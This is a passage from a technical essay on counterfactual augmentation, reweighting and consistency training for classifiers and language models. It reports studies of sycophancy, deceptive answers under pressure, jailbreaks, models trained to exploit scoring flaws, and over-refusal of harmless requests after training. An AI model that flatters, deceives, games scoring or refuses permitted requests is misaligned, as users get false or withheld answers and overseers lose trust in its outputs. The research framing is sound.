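For the original reviews, the last ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for romance and 1/9 for horror. If a review's core features give an 80% chance that it is favourable, the odds are 4 to 1. A classifier trained on the original reviews multiplies these odds by the ratio, which gives 36 to 1 (97%) for a romance and 4 to 9 (31%) for a horror film. After augmentation, the ratio is 1 for both genres, so the classifier gives 80% for both.

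Matton and colleagues instead leave the model as it is and, at test time, average its predictions over the edited versions of each input. In the example, the simple average of 97% and 31% is 64%, which is underconfident, but they prove that simple averaging ranks all inputs in the same order as the best invariant classifier. Recovering the correct 80% requires weighting the two predictions by how common each genre is among training reviews with those core features, here 74% and 26%.

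Their experiments test the theory fairly cleanly. In the first task, six open-weight language models graded solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution came with a sentence saying that the user thought it was correct, thought it was incorrect or was unsure. The user's opinion has no effect on whether the solution is right, and a simple rule can swap the sentence, so irrelevance and faithful edits hold by construction. In the training data, one of the three sentences accompanied 95% of the solutions with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed this. The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies. Gender was the spurious attribute, and a language model wrote the edits. The table gives the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

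| Models fine-tuned to predict the label | Grading mathematics | Attorney or paralegal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the correlated data | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| The same models, predictions averaged over edits | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

The models trained on correlated data did far worse than guessing, as one would expect if they had learned the shortcut. Balanced data removed most of the problem. The balanced examples were real rather than edited, but perfect edits would produce the same distribution. The score of 0.791 in mathematics may simply mean that the task is hard for models of this size, which have at most 12 billion parameters.

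### What imperfect edits cost

Lemma 2 of Feder, Wald and colleagues is meant to cover imperfect edits and limited data. For a classifier h, it gives the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ:

R⊥(h) ≤ R̂_aug(h) + √(log(1/δ)/N) + (1/K) Σ_z d(z) + λ_aug.

- R⊥(h) is the classifier's error rate in the balanced population, which is what we want to know.
- R̂_aug(h) is its error rate on the augmented training data.
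- The square root allows for chance in the choice of examples. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it comes to 5.5 percentage points. N counts the original texts, not the 2,000 rows, because the two versions of a review are not independent evidence.
- d(z) is the total variation distance between the edited texts with value z and the true counterfactual texts. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap.
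- λ_aug is the extra error, in the balanced population, of the classifier that is best on the edited texts compared with the one that is truly best.

With perfect edits the last two terms vanish, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The bound is weaker than it looks because it holds for a classifier chosen in advance, while training chooses one after seeing the data, because it fits them. A lookup table that memorised all 2,000 rows would have an augmented error of zero but be useless on new reviews. For a finite list of M candidate classifiers, the standard fix is to replace log(1/δ) with log(M/δ). With a million candidates, the allowance in the example rises from 5.5 to 13 points. A neural network has vastly more possible settings than that, so the fix would need some other measure of its complexity.

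The distance d(z) causes a different problem, because it can be large even when the edits do no harm. Suppose the edits are perfect except that the editing program uses curly quotation marks, which no reviewer does. A classifier that ignores the quotation marks is unaffected by them. But in the two-genre example, half the texts in each genre are edited, so the distance is 0.5 and the bound is above 50%, which a coin toss would also satisfy. With 50 caregivers who write equally many notes, 98% of the notes in each style would be edits and the distance would be 0.98.

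The curly quotation marks can do great harm to a classifier that notices them. Of the 500 edited horror reviews in the table above, 450 are favourable. A classifier could therefore predict from genre in texts with straight quotation marks, make the opposite prediction in texts with curly ones, and be right on 90% of the augmented data, compared with 85% for the core rule. In deployment every text has straight quotation marks, so this classifier would predict from genre alone. Passing every review through the program, including those whose genre stays the same, would remove the clue. But it would also raise the distance from 0.5 to 1, which makes the bound worse even though the training data are better.

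Feder, Wald and colleagues mention that other distances give tighter bounds, and cite *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010), whose reasoning their proof follows. A distance that counts only differences the candidate classifiers can detect would solve the problem if they couldn't detect punctuation, but a language model can.

The lemma as printed also contains an error. Its distance compares the edited texts with the true ones but ignores their labels. Suppose half of all reviews sound positive, and the tone agrees with the rating in 60% of true counterfactual texts. An editor who knows the ratings rewrites every review and unintentionally makes the tone agree in 90%. Half of the edited texts still sound positive, so the distance can be zero. Judging by tone is the best rule in both populations, so λ_aug is also zero. The bound then puts the rule's true error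 rate of 40% below 10% plus the allowance for chance, which is false for any reasonably large sample. Comparing texts together with their labels fixes the error, because the distance becomes 0.3, exactly the gap between 10% and 40%. The example is plausible because the editing methods that Feder, Wald and colleagues propose include the label among their inputs.

### The alternative of reweighting

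A developer can also imitate the balanced population without editing anything, by giving each example the weight

w = P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

In the example, the 900 reviews whose genre agrees with their rating each get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and the other 100 each get 0.25/0.05, or 5. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 250, and predicting the rating from genre is right 50% of the time. Makar and colleagues prove that the weighted error on average equals the error in the balanced population. With unlimited data, reweighting would produce the same classifier as perfect augmentation, without needing faithful edits.

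The drawback is that 100 reviews now carry half the total weight, so a few odd or mislabelled ones can change the result. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, measure this cost by the average squared weight, which they show to be

d₂ = Σ P_target² / P_train,

where the sum here runs over the four combinations of rating and genre. This gives 2 × 0.25²/0.45 + 2 × 0.25²/0.05, or about 2.78. As a rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted reviews are worth about 1,000/2.78, or 360, reviews from the balanced population. Discarding examples until all four groups are equal would leave 200.

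Feder, Wald and colleagues cite this result in their comparison, but the formula they print has the training distribution in the numerator and the target in the denominator. With the same numbers, their formula gives 2 × 0.45²/0.25 + 2 × 0.05²/0.25 = 1.64. The difference between the two versions grows quickly as the correlation gets stronger.

| Genre agrees with rating | Largest weight | d₂ as Cortes and colleagues define it | Formula as printed by Feder, Wald and colleagues | Worth of 1,000 weighted reviews |
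|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 640 |
| 90% | 5 | 2.78 | 1.64 | 360 |
| 99% | 50 | 25.25 | 1.96 | 40 |

In examples like this one, the printed formula never exceeds 2, which would mean that reweighting at most doubles the data a developer needs. The correct value has no upper limit, so the error understates the case for augmentation.

For one classifier chosen in advance, the bound of Cortes and colleagues for reweighting allows for a chance error of 13.9 percentage points with 1,000 reviews and 90% agreement, and 49 points with 99% agreement. Augmentation's allowance is 5.5 points in both cases, plus whatever error the imperfect edits add. By these bounds, the edits have to be very good for augmentation to be preferable at 90% agreement, adding no more than about 8 points, but can add up to 43 at 99%. In simulations by Feder, Wald and colleagues, augmentation also stayed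 ahead until they heavily corrupted the edits.

Two upper bounds can't show which method is better, since either may be far from the true value. But reweighting does have a real drawback. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with d₂, and in one of their simulations, where the training points were much less spread out than the target points, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. Capping the largest weights, a common remedy, did not help in the simulation where they tried it.

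Combining reweighting with a penalty worked better for Makar and colleagues. They trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays on a sample in which most of the women had pneumonia and most of the men did not. On test data where sex and pneumonia were less strongly associated, the chance that a model ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one was 0.62 with ordinary training, 0.69 with reweighting, and 0.75 with reweighting and the marginal MMD penalty. That penalty is normally wrong for an anti-causal task, but reweighting makes Y and Z independent, so the core features are then independent of Z too.

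Reweighting can't make up for a combination that never occurs in the training data, such as favourable horror reviews. An editor can still write some, drawing on knowledge of how people praise horror films. Feder, Wald and colleagues accordingly describe counterfactual examples as embodying causal knowledge rather than as more data. But when a combination is missing, the developer also has no real examples to check the editor's work against.

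## Whether the changed attribute is irrelevant to the right answer

No dataset can confirm the irrelevance assumption, that changing Z leaves the right answer unchanged. Data show how Z and the label are associated, but not whether a good model should use that association, so someone who understands the task has to decide. For example, if toxic comments often contain the word "gay", the word may be a spurious attribute, because people are insulting gay people in terms that would be toxic anyway, or it may be part of what makes the comments toxic, because people are using the word itself as an insult.

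Methods that look for the right answer without labels still require someone to judge which attributes are irrelevant to it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most such methods picked up whichever feature was most salient to the model, such as a statement's political leaning when the task was to judge its truth.

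### Swaps that change the correct label

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) studied classifiers that flag toxic comments. The baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Neither sentence is rude, so it is reasonable to assume that the swapped word is irrelevant to the right label. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ by the same swap, but the first is more likely to be toxic because internet users often use "gay", but not "straight", as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual.

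Requiring equal outputs for asymmetric pairs can harm the group the method was meant to protect. Garg and colleagues worked with 50 identity terms. Suppose a comment is toxic with one of them, because it repeats a stereotype about that group, and harmless with the other 49. If a classifier must give all 50 versions the same output, its most accurate choice is a 2% chance of toxicity for each, so it fails to flag the toxic one. With augmentation, all 49 edited copies get the wrong label if the original comment was the toxic version, but only one does if the original was harmless.

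For this reason, Garg and colleagues trained one version of their model with a penalty that applied only to comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. The restriction removes some wrong pairs but not all, since a harmless "That's so straight" is still paired with "That's so gay". They also tried replacing every identity term with the same placeholder, which guarantees equal outputs for single-word swaps but allows no exceptions. Both methods made predictions less sensitive to identity terms without reducing overall accuracy. But Garg and colleagues stress that the degree and direction of asymmetry vary with the task and the cultural sensitivities of the people it serves, so no general list of safe swaps exists.

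Some questions have different right answers for different groups. If a user asks whether a 60-year-old patient should consider prostate screening, the answer depends on the patient's sex. Fairness researchers use the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to treat groups differently where the facts or the context require it. The patient's sex does not affect whether a letter they wrote is grammatical, so whether an attribute is irrelevant depends on the question. A developer who swaps "man" and "woman" throughout a training set assumes that the change is irrelevant to the right answer in every example, usually without reading the examples. Some later work on reward models therefore labels each pair according to whether the answer should stay the same, should change, or could do either.

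### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training uses label-preserving edits to train language models. Here Z is a cue in the prompt, such as the user's remark "I think the answer is B". Adding or removing such a remark is easy, so the main question is whether the model should ignore it.

The method known as bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It has three steps:

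1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue that points to an answer option chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the prompt with the cue.

No step requires knowing the correct answer. The option suggested in the cue is chosen at random, so it is sometimes correct. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to treat a user's suggestion as a sign that an option is wrong.

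Chua and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, and measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed there. When the cue was a suggestion from the user, the difference fell from 23 to 3 percentage points. Across eight kinds of cue that were not in the training data, the average fell from 43 to 27 points. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on its own answers without any cues, which lowered the two figures only to 16 and 38 points, so the pairs account for most of the improvement. The training may also have made the model worse at tasks that require it to repeat a user's mistakes, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

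Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Activation consistency training, or ACT, minimises

average of ‖h(X(z)) − h₀(X)‖² over layers and tokens,

where X is the prompt without the cue, h gives the activations of the model in training, and h₀ gives those of the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. An earlier test had suggested that this might work. When Irpan and colleagues overwrote the activations of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, with those from the prompt without the cue, it resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time instead of 49%.

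They trained five Google models to resist two kinds of cue. One was a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, which tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The other was a jailbreak, text meant to make a model answer a harmful request, for example by asking it to play a character who never refuses. The table gives the share of wrong suggestions each model resisted and the share of harmful requests it answered on ClearHarm, a jailbreak test.

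| Model | Resisted wrong suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | Answered harmful request: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

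In the sycophancy experiments, BCT changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than two points. In the jailbreak experiments, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.1% of one set of harmless requests that look harmful before BCT, and only 73.1% after it. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of such requests to the training data would help, but they warn that models may learn to ignore too much.

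The irrelevance assumption is easier to defend for jailbreaks than for suggestions. Asking a model to play a character doesn't change whether it should explain how to make a bomb. But a user who suggests an answer may be right, so the suggestion can be evidence about the correct answer.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

The tests above used wrong suggestions, so they could not show what happens when the suggestion is correct. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested both. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was correct in 239 cases. They compared four methods: BCT, ACT, a method that matches the model's attention patterns (AttCT), and a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model for giving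 the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it (RMCT).

All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. On test questions it could answer alone, Gemma followed 49% of the wrong suggestions before training and between 9% and 26% after, depending on the method. Llama's rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%.

Gupta and colleagues then measured the harmful drop, which is the fall in how often a wrong cue misled the model on questions it could answer alone, and the helpful drop, which is the fall in how often a correct cue led it to the right answer on questions it could not answer alone. They counted a method as selective if the harmful drop was at least 5 percentage points and the helpful drop was at most half the harmful drop. No method came close to being selective. The last two columns of the table show how much of the harmful influence training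 removed when the cue came at the start of the prompt, as in training, and when it came at the end.

| Model and method | Harmful drop (points) | Helpful drop (points) | Helpful ÷ harmful | Harmful influence removed: cue at start | Cue at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 25.2 | 30.9 | 1.23 | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.32 | 91.2% | 2.5% |
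| Gemma, RMCT | 37.7 | 41.6 | 1.10 | 92.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 4.1 | 14.6 | 3.55 | 72.0% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 18.6 | 24.7 | 1.33 | 92.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 17.1 | 23.2 | 1.36 | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 38.0 | 47.3 | 1.24 | 97.3% | 61.5% |

The ratio of 3.55 is an outlier because, averaged over all cue positions, BCT hardly reduced the harmful influence on Llama. The other seven ratios lie between 1.10 and 1.36.

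The two drops come from different questions, which might explain why they are similar. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, adding a cue that pointed to either the correct answer or another wrong option. With BCT, Gemma's rate of following the correct cue fell from 62% to 6%, and its rate of following the wrong one fell from 57% to 5%. The other methods showed the same pattern, with the two drops never more than 7 points apart.

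Training was also much less effective when the cue came after the answer options. Llama with RMCT was the main exception. Gemma with RMCT appears to be another, but it had developed a preference for answering D, which would make it look resistant to any cue naming another letter. Placing the training cues at several positions made BCT work on both models when the cue came at the end of the prompt, but it halved the effect on Llama when the cue came first and did not make either model selective.

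Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text, and earlier work had identified a few that carry a cue to the answer. To check whether training had stopped them from doing this, Gupta and colleagues took the errors that cues still caused and reset those heads to their values without the cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, while resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The models evidently still used the same mechanism whenever a cue misled them.

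These small models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. But Tang and Khanna found similar losses in larger reasoning models, in experiments described below.

### The cost of ignoring a good hint

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without hints, and users' hints are right 90% of the time. If the hints are as reliable on the questions the model gets wrong as on those it gets right, 1,000 questions divide as follows.

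| | Hint right | Hint wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right alone | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Model wrong alone | 360 | 40 | 400 |

A model that ignores every hint answers 600 questions correctly, while a model that follows every hint answers 900 correctly. Compared with following every hint, ignoring them all avoids 60 errors but loses 360 correct answers. A model that followed a hint only when its own answer was wrong and the hint was right would answer 960 correctly. An evaluation that uses only wrong hints covers only the 100 cases in the "Hint wrong" column, where ignoring hints never reduces accuracy.

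In general, following every hint instead of none changes accuracy by q − p, where q is how often the hints are right and p is how often the model is right alone. If the hints were right only 40% of the time, following them all would lower this model's accuracy by 20 points. So ignoring hints can be sensible for a strong model with poorly informed users, or where an attacker chooses the hints. But the comparison has to be made for each kind of question, since a model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 30% of the time on a topic its user knows well.

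A model can do better than either extreme by weighing the hint against its own beliefs. With four options and wrong hints spread evenly over the other three, a hint that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the suggested option, relative to any other, by 0.9/(0.1/3) = 27. The model should keep its own answer only if, before seeing the hint, it considered that answer more than 27 times as likely as the suggested one. If hints are chosen at random, they are right 25% of the time, so the multiplier is 1 and the hint gives no information. Chua and colleagues used random cues, so ignoring the cue was the right thing to do on their training data.

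A user's hint satisfies the irrelevance assumption, because nothing the user writes can change the answer to an arithmetic problem. But a knowledgeable user's hint is still evidence about the answer, since the right answer (Y) influenced the hint (Z). Feder, Wald and colleagues' argument for augmentation excludes this case, because it requires that neither Y nor Z causes the other. To justify training a model to ignore a cue, a developer has to show both that the cue doesn't change the right answer and that it provides no dependable evidence of what that answer is.

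### Which targets could teach a model when to trust a cue

The loss in BCT is

−E[log f(Ŷ | X(z))], with Ŷ drawn from f₀(· | X),

where f₀ is the original model and Ŷ its answer without the cue. The loss is lowest when f(· | X(z)) = f₀(· | X) for every z, so that the cue makes no difference. The correct label does not appear in the formula. If we replaced random hints with hints that are right 90% of the time, each question would keep the same target, and ignoring the hint would still be optimal. The loss therefore can't reward a model for telling good hints from bad ones.

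Some training examples teach the model to reject correct cues. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the target disagreed with the correct cue in 144 of the 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama, because the original model had answered those questions wrongly. A model might still happen to generalise in a way that keeps it selective, but their results show no sign of this when the cue comes before the options, where training works best.

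Targets that reflect whether a cue is right could in principle do better, and Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds with BCT. For the first, they used the calculation above to shift the model's own answer probabilities towards the suggested option, as if cues were right 80% of the time, and drew the target from the result. For the second, they used the correct labels to keep the model's answer if it was right, replace it with the correct answer if only the cue was right, and discard the example if both were wrong. On Gemma, the helpful drop was 1.45 times the harmful drop with the first kind of target and 1.06 times with the second, compared with 1.26 times for ordinary BCT. Both kinds mostly weakened the cue's influence overall. On Llama, neither clearly reduced the influence of wrong cues.

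A likely reason is that the prompts contained little evidence of whether a hint was reliable. If every hint is a single sentence such as "I believe the answer is B", a model can learn how much weight to give hints on average and can check whether B seems plausible, but it can't distinguish an expert's hint from a guess. Selective training probably needs prompts that contain some evidence of reliability, such as the user's working, as well as targets that reward the right answer. Gupta and colleagues cite a more encouraging approach, in which another group used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on prompts whose cues were right half the time. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right.

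Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, compared several kinds of target on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of their training examples contained an instruction to please the user and a false claim by the user. They counted an answer as deceptive if the model affirmed a claim that it did not make when asked neutrally. Three of the targets were:

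- The model's response to the neutral question, as in BCT.
- The same response, with a short opening to its reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and decides not to give in. Tang and Khanna combined this with examples of legitimate instructions for the model to keep following, and call the method PACT.
- The response the model gave under pressure when also told to be honest, kept only if it was correct.

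Each cell in the table gives the result for QwQ first and R1 second.

| | Before training | Neutral response | PACT | Honesty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 66.6% / 50.4% | 0.7% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 2.5% | 4.4% / 17.6% |
| Agreed with a user who was right | 91.5% / 88.9% | 76.3% / 50.0% | 77.0% / 52.8% | 90.4% / 86.1% |
| Followed harmless system instructions | 94.2% / 82.4% | 74.8% / 54.8% | 93.6% / 81.4% | 95.2% / 80.8% |
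| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 / 28 | 2 / 2 | 28 / 25 | 26 / 23 |

When trained with the neutral response as the target, the models stopped deceiving but also ignored much of their context. They often gave away surprises they had been asked to keep secret. Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness" and attribute it to targets that the model had written without seeing the context. PACT avoided most of the damage but still reduced agreement with users who were right.

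Only the honesty instruction largely preserved that agreement. This fits the argument about the loss, since the model wrote those targets with the user's suggestion in context and the filter used the correct answer. But the instruction left more deception in place, especially on R1, and under pressure the models recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost.

### When ignoring the cue is defensible

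Tang and Khanna reply that their PACT models can still read the user's suggestion but decline to defer to it. On questions that QwQ could answer alone, it agreed with a correct user 91% of the time, compared with 95% before. On questions it could not answer, its agreement with a correct user fell from 82% to 30%, and its acceptance of false suggestions fell from 58% to 4%. They argue that the model can't tell true suggestions from false ones on these questions, so refusing to affirm either is a legitimate policy.

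This is a fair defence of honesty, since a model that confirms a false belief can mislead its user even if it has no better answer. But the original QwQ accepted 82% of correct suggestions and only 58% of false ones, which suggests that it could partly tell them apart. R1's agreement with correct users also fell from 96% to 77% on questions it could answer alone, so uncertainty about the answer does not explain the drop.

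Even where ignoring the cue is right, the method assumes that the model's answer without the cue is good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this assumption by fine-tuning open-weight models to behave badly in one of four ways and then applying consistency training. The table shows the average change in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs for each method.

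| Behaviour trained in beforehand | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful examples, such as risky financial advice | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a spurious attribute of restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The first two rows are strong evidence for consistency training, since almost every run improved. Neither change in the third row was statistically significant, so it is unsafe to assume that consistency training removes the kind of shortcut that augmentation was designed to address. On sycophancy, the increase was significant for ACT but not for BCT.

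Africa and Mani attribute the apparent conflict between the last row and Irpan and colleagues' results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues trained models that usually answered well without the cue. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their answers were often sycophantic even without the cue, and training spread this fault to prompts with cues. Irpan and colleagues had recognised that training could make a model consistently unsafe, so for their jailbreak data they kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly.

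Africa and Mani's own training pairs also show how easily a developer can misjudge whether an attribute is irrelevant. In one, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to do anything with it or leave it in a savings account. The version with the cue adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and the model learns to answer as if the user had not said so. Ignoring that statement may be right for an emergency fund, but for most other investment questions, a financial adviser would need to know how much risk the client is willing to take.

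## Whether the edited text is the true counterfactual

The faithful-edit assumption can fail even when the changed attribute is irrelevant to the right answer, because the edited text X̂(z) may differ from X(z), the text the same author would have written had Z been z. Swapping one stock sentence for another carries little risk, but nobody has the true counterfactual of a film review or clinical note to compare with the rewritten version.

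### Three texts an editor might produce

Suppose a terse reviewer gives a horror film 3 stars and writes "Slow, clumsy horror. The ghost is the best actor." An editor who changes the genre to romance could aim for any of three texts.

| What the editor aims for | Result |
|---|---|
| The smallest change to the words | "Slow, clumsy romance. The ghost is the best actor." |
| A typical 3-star review of a romance | "I wanted to love this sweet story, but the leads never clicked for me." |
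| What this reviewer would have written | "Slow, clumsy romance. The dog is the best actor." |

Research on explaining models often uses "counterfactual" to mean the smallest change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) defines it as the nearest text that changes the model's output, which is the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). This definition places no condition on how the text was produced. The same paper measures closeness as 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Counted in words, the version that keeps the ghost scores 8/9 and the version with the dog scores 7/9, so closeness ranks the wrong edit first.

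The leftover ghost can undo the benefit of augmentation. In the earlier set of 1,000 reviews, genre agreed with the rating 90% of the time. Suppose every horror review mentions a ghost and no romance review does. If the editor changes only the genre word, both versions of each horror review contain a ghost and have the same rating. Then 900 of the 1,000 texts with ghosts are unfavourable, and 900 of the 1,000 without ghosts are favourable. The word "horror" no longer predicts the rating, but "ghost" still predicts it with 90% accuracy.

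The typical romance review has a different fault, since it changes the author as well as the genre. In the causal graph from the argument for augmentation, Y → X* → X ← Z, real 3-star romance reviews have the same distribution as the romance versions of 3-star horror reviews. They can therefore replace the counterfactuals if training only averages the loss over texts, although this is a form of reweighting. They are unsuitable if training also penalises the gap between the model's outputs on paired texts, because two authors who give the same rating may differ in their core features. They are also unsuitable if something outside the graph, such as a taste for dark themes, affects both which film an author reviews and which words they use.

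### Guessing who wrote the text

An editor has to infer what kind of author wrote a text to write what that author would have written instead. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that always assuming the most likely kind of author can leave a gap in the training pairs. The task is again to predict a product review's helpfulness, with sentiment as Z. Half of the reviewers like the product. Whether or not they like it, 90% are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic.

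| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward (90%) | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic (10%) | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

A review with a positive tone comes from either a straightforward fan or a sarcastic critic. Straightforward fans write 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of all reviews, and sarcastic critics write 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so the probability that a fan wrote this one is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. If the author had felt the opposite way about the product, the fan would have written a negative review and the critic a neutral one. So the counterfactual text is negative with probability 0.9 and neutral with probability 0.1.

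An editor who always assumes the most likely reading will turn 500 positive reviews into 500 negative ones, when the correct result is about 450 negative and 50 neutral. None of these pairs links a positive review to a neutral one, so training on them doesn't prevent the classifier from treating neutral reviews differently.

The example works as a practical warning only if the training data contains no neutral reviews. Only sarcastic fans write neutral reviews, so an editor who started from one would know the author's type and would produce a positive version, and that pair would supply the missing link. Since 5% of all reviews are neutral, they would be absent only from a small or filtered dataset.

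The formal proof uses a numerical example that more data cannot repair. Let X = Z + 2U, where Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An editor who sees X = 1 has two possible explanations:

- Z = 1 and U = 0, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
- Z = −1 and U = 1, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The editor assumes the second explanation, changes Z to 1 and gets X = 3. By the same reasoning, the editor pairs −1 with −3. No pair connects a positive number to a negative one, so a model may give the two groups different outputs. But U = 0 in a fifth of cases, and in those cases changing Z moves X between 1 and −1, which changes such a model's output.

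Mouli and colleagues prove that editing from the most likely value of Z never imposes more invariance than the definition requires, and in general imposes less. They propose drawing the assumed value from P(Z | X), or covering every likely value, for example by suggesting contexts to human editors. In the review example, the editor would treat one positive review in ten as written by a sarcastic critic, so the developer would have to know how common sarcasm is. A record of Z would make this unnecessary here, because a positive tone combined with a one-star rating reveals the sarcasm.

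### Using other records to fill the gaps

Sometimes the original text lacks information that the counterfactual would contain. Feder, Wald and colleagues give the example of two caregivers. Caregiver A usually sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. Caregiver B rarely records it. To rewrite one of B's notes as A would have written it, an editor needs the reading that B left out. A language model that has seen only A's notes may invent a high reading, mistaking a fact about A's patients for part of A's style.

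Suppose that half of the hospital's patients have high blood pressure, compared with 80% of A's patients. Then 80% of A's notes report high blood pressure, but only 50% would do so if A wrote about everyone. The proposed solution is to give the editor auxiliary records, M, such as vital signs, medications and laboratory results. Two assumptions then make it possible to work out the distribution of counterfactual notes:

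- Ignorability: among patients with the same records, the note a given caregiver would write is independent of which caregiver the patient actually had, or X(z) ⊥ Z | M. This fails if A tends to get patients who look sicker than their records suggest.
- Positivity: every caregiver has seen patients with every kind of record. Otherwise there are no examples of how A describes some patients. The formal statement in the paper requires only that each kind of record occurs, which is too weak, but the later discussion recognises the stronger condition.

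Under these assumptions,

P(X(z)) = Σ_m P(X | Z = z, M = m) P(M = m).

In the example, the formula gives equal weight to A's notes on patients with high and normal blood pressure, so it produces the correct 50%. A developer can also use the formula to check the edits, by taking patients with similar records and comparing the notes A wrote with the notes an editor wrote in A's style. If a statistical test can easily tell the two sets of notes apart, the edits are poor. Edits that pass the test resemble A's notes as a group, but any one of them may still differ from what A would have written about that patient.

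### Two ways to estimate the missing text

For individual notes, Feder, Wald and colleagues add a constant-effect assumption and use difference-in-differences, a standard method in economics. They work with a vector of numbers that a language model computes from each note. Patient i has a progress note, written during the stay, and a discharge summary, written at the end. To estimate the summary that A would have written, they find a patient j with similar records and the same earlier caregiver, whose summary A did write. The estimate is

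x̂ᵢ(A) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre),

where "pre" marks the progress notes. If one number in the vector is 10 in i's progress note, 12 in j's progress note and 7 in j's summary, the estimate is 10 + (7 − 12) = 5. The constant-effect assumption is that the change from progress note to summary depends only on the caregiver and the records. Since the formula leaves out i's own summary, it misses anything that happened to i late in the stay unless the records show it.

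The other procedure produces readable text. It selects examples that match the original's records but have the desired value of Z, then asks a language model to rewrite the original in their style. Feder, Wald and colleagues tried it with GPT-4 on CEBaB, a dataset of short restaurant reviews, where Z was whether the review mentioned the food. The dataset includes the reviewers' ratings of the food, service, noise and ambience. When GPT-4 adds a remark about food to a review that had none, the reviewer's food rating can therefore indicate whether the remark should be favourable.

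They selected reviews so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall rating, and trained simple classifiers based on word counts. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy with and without this correlation.

| Training method | Original data | Planted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Rewriting in the style of a random review | 0.80 | 0.62 |
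| Rewriting in the style of a review with matching ratings | 0.84 | 0.70 |
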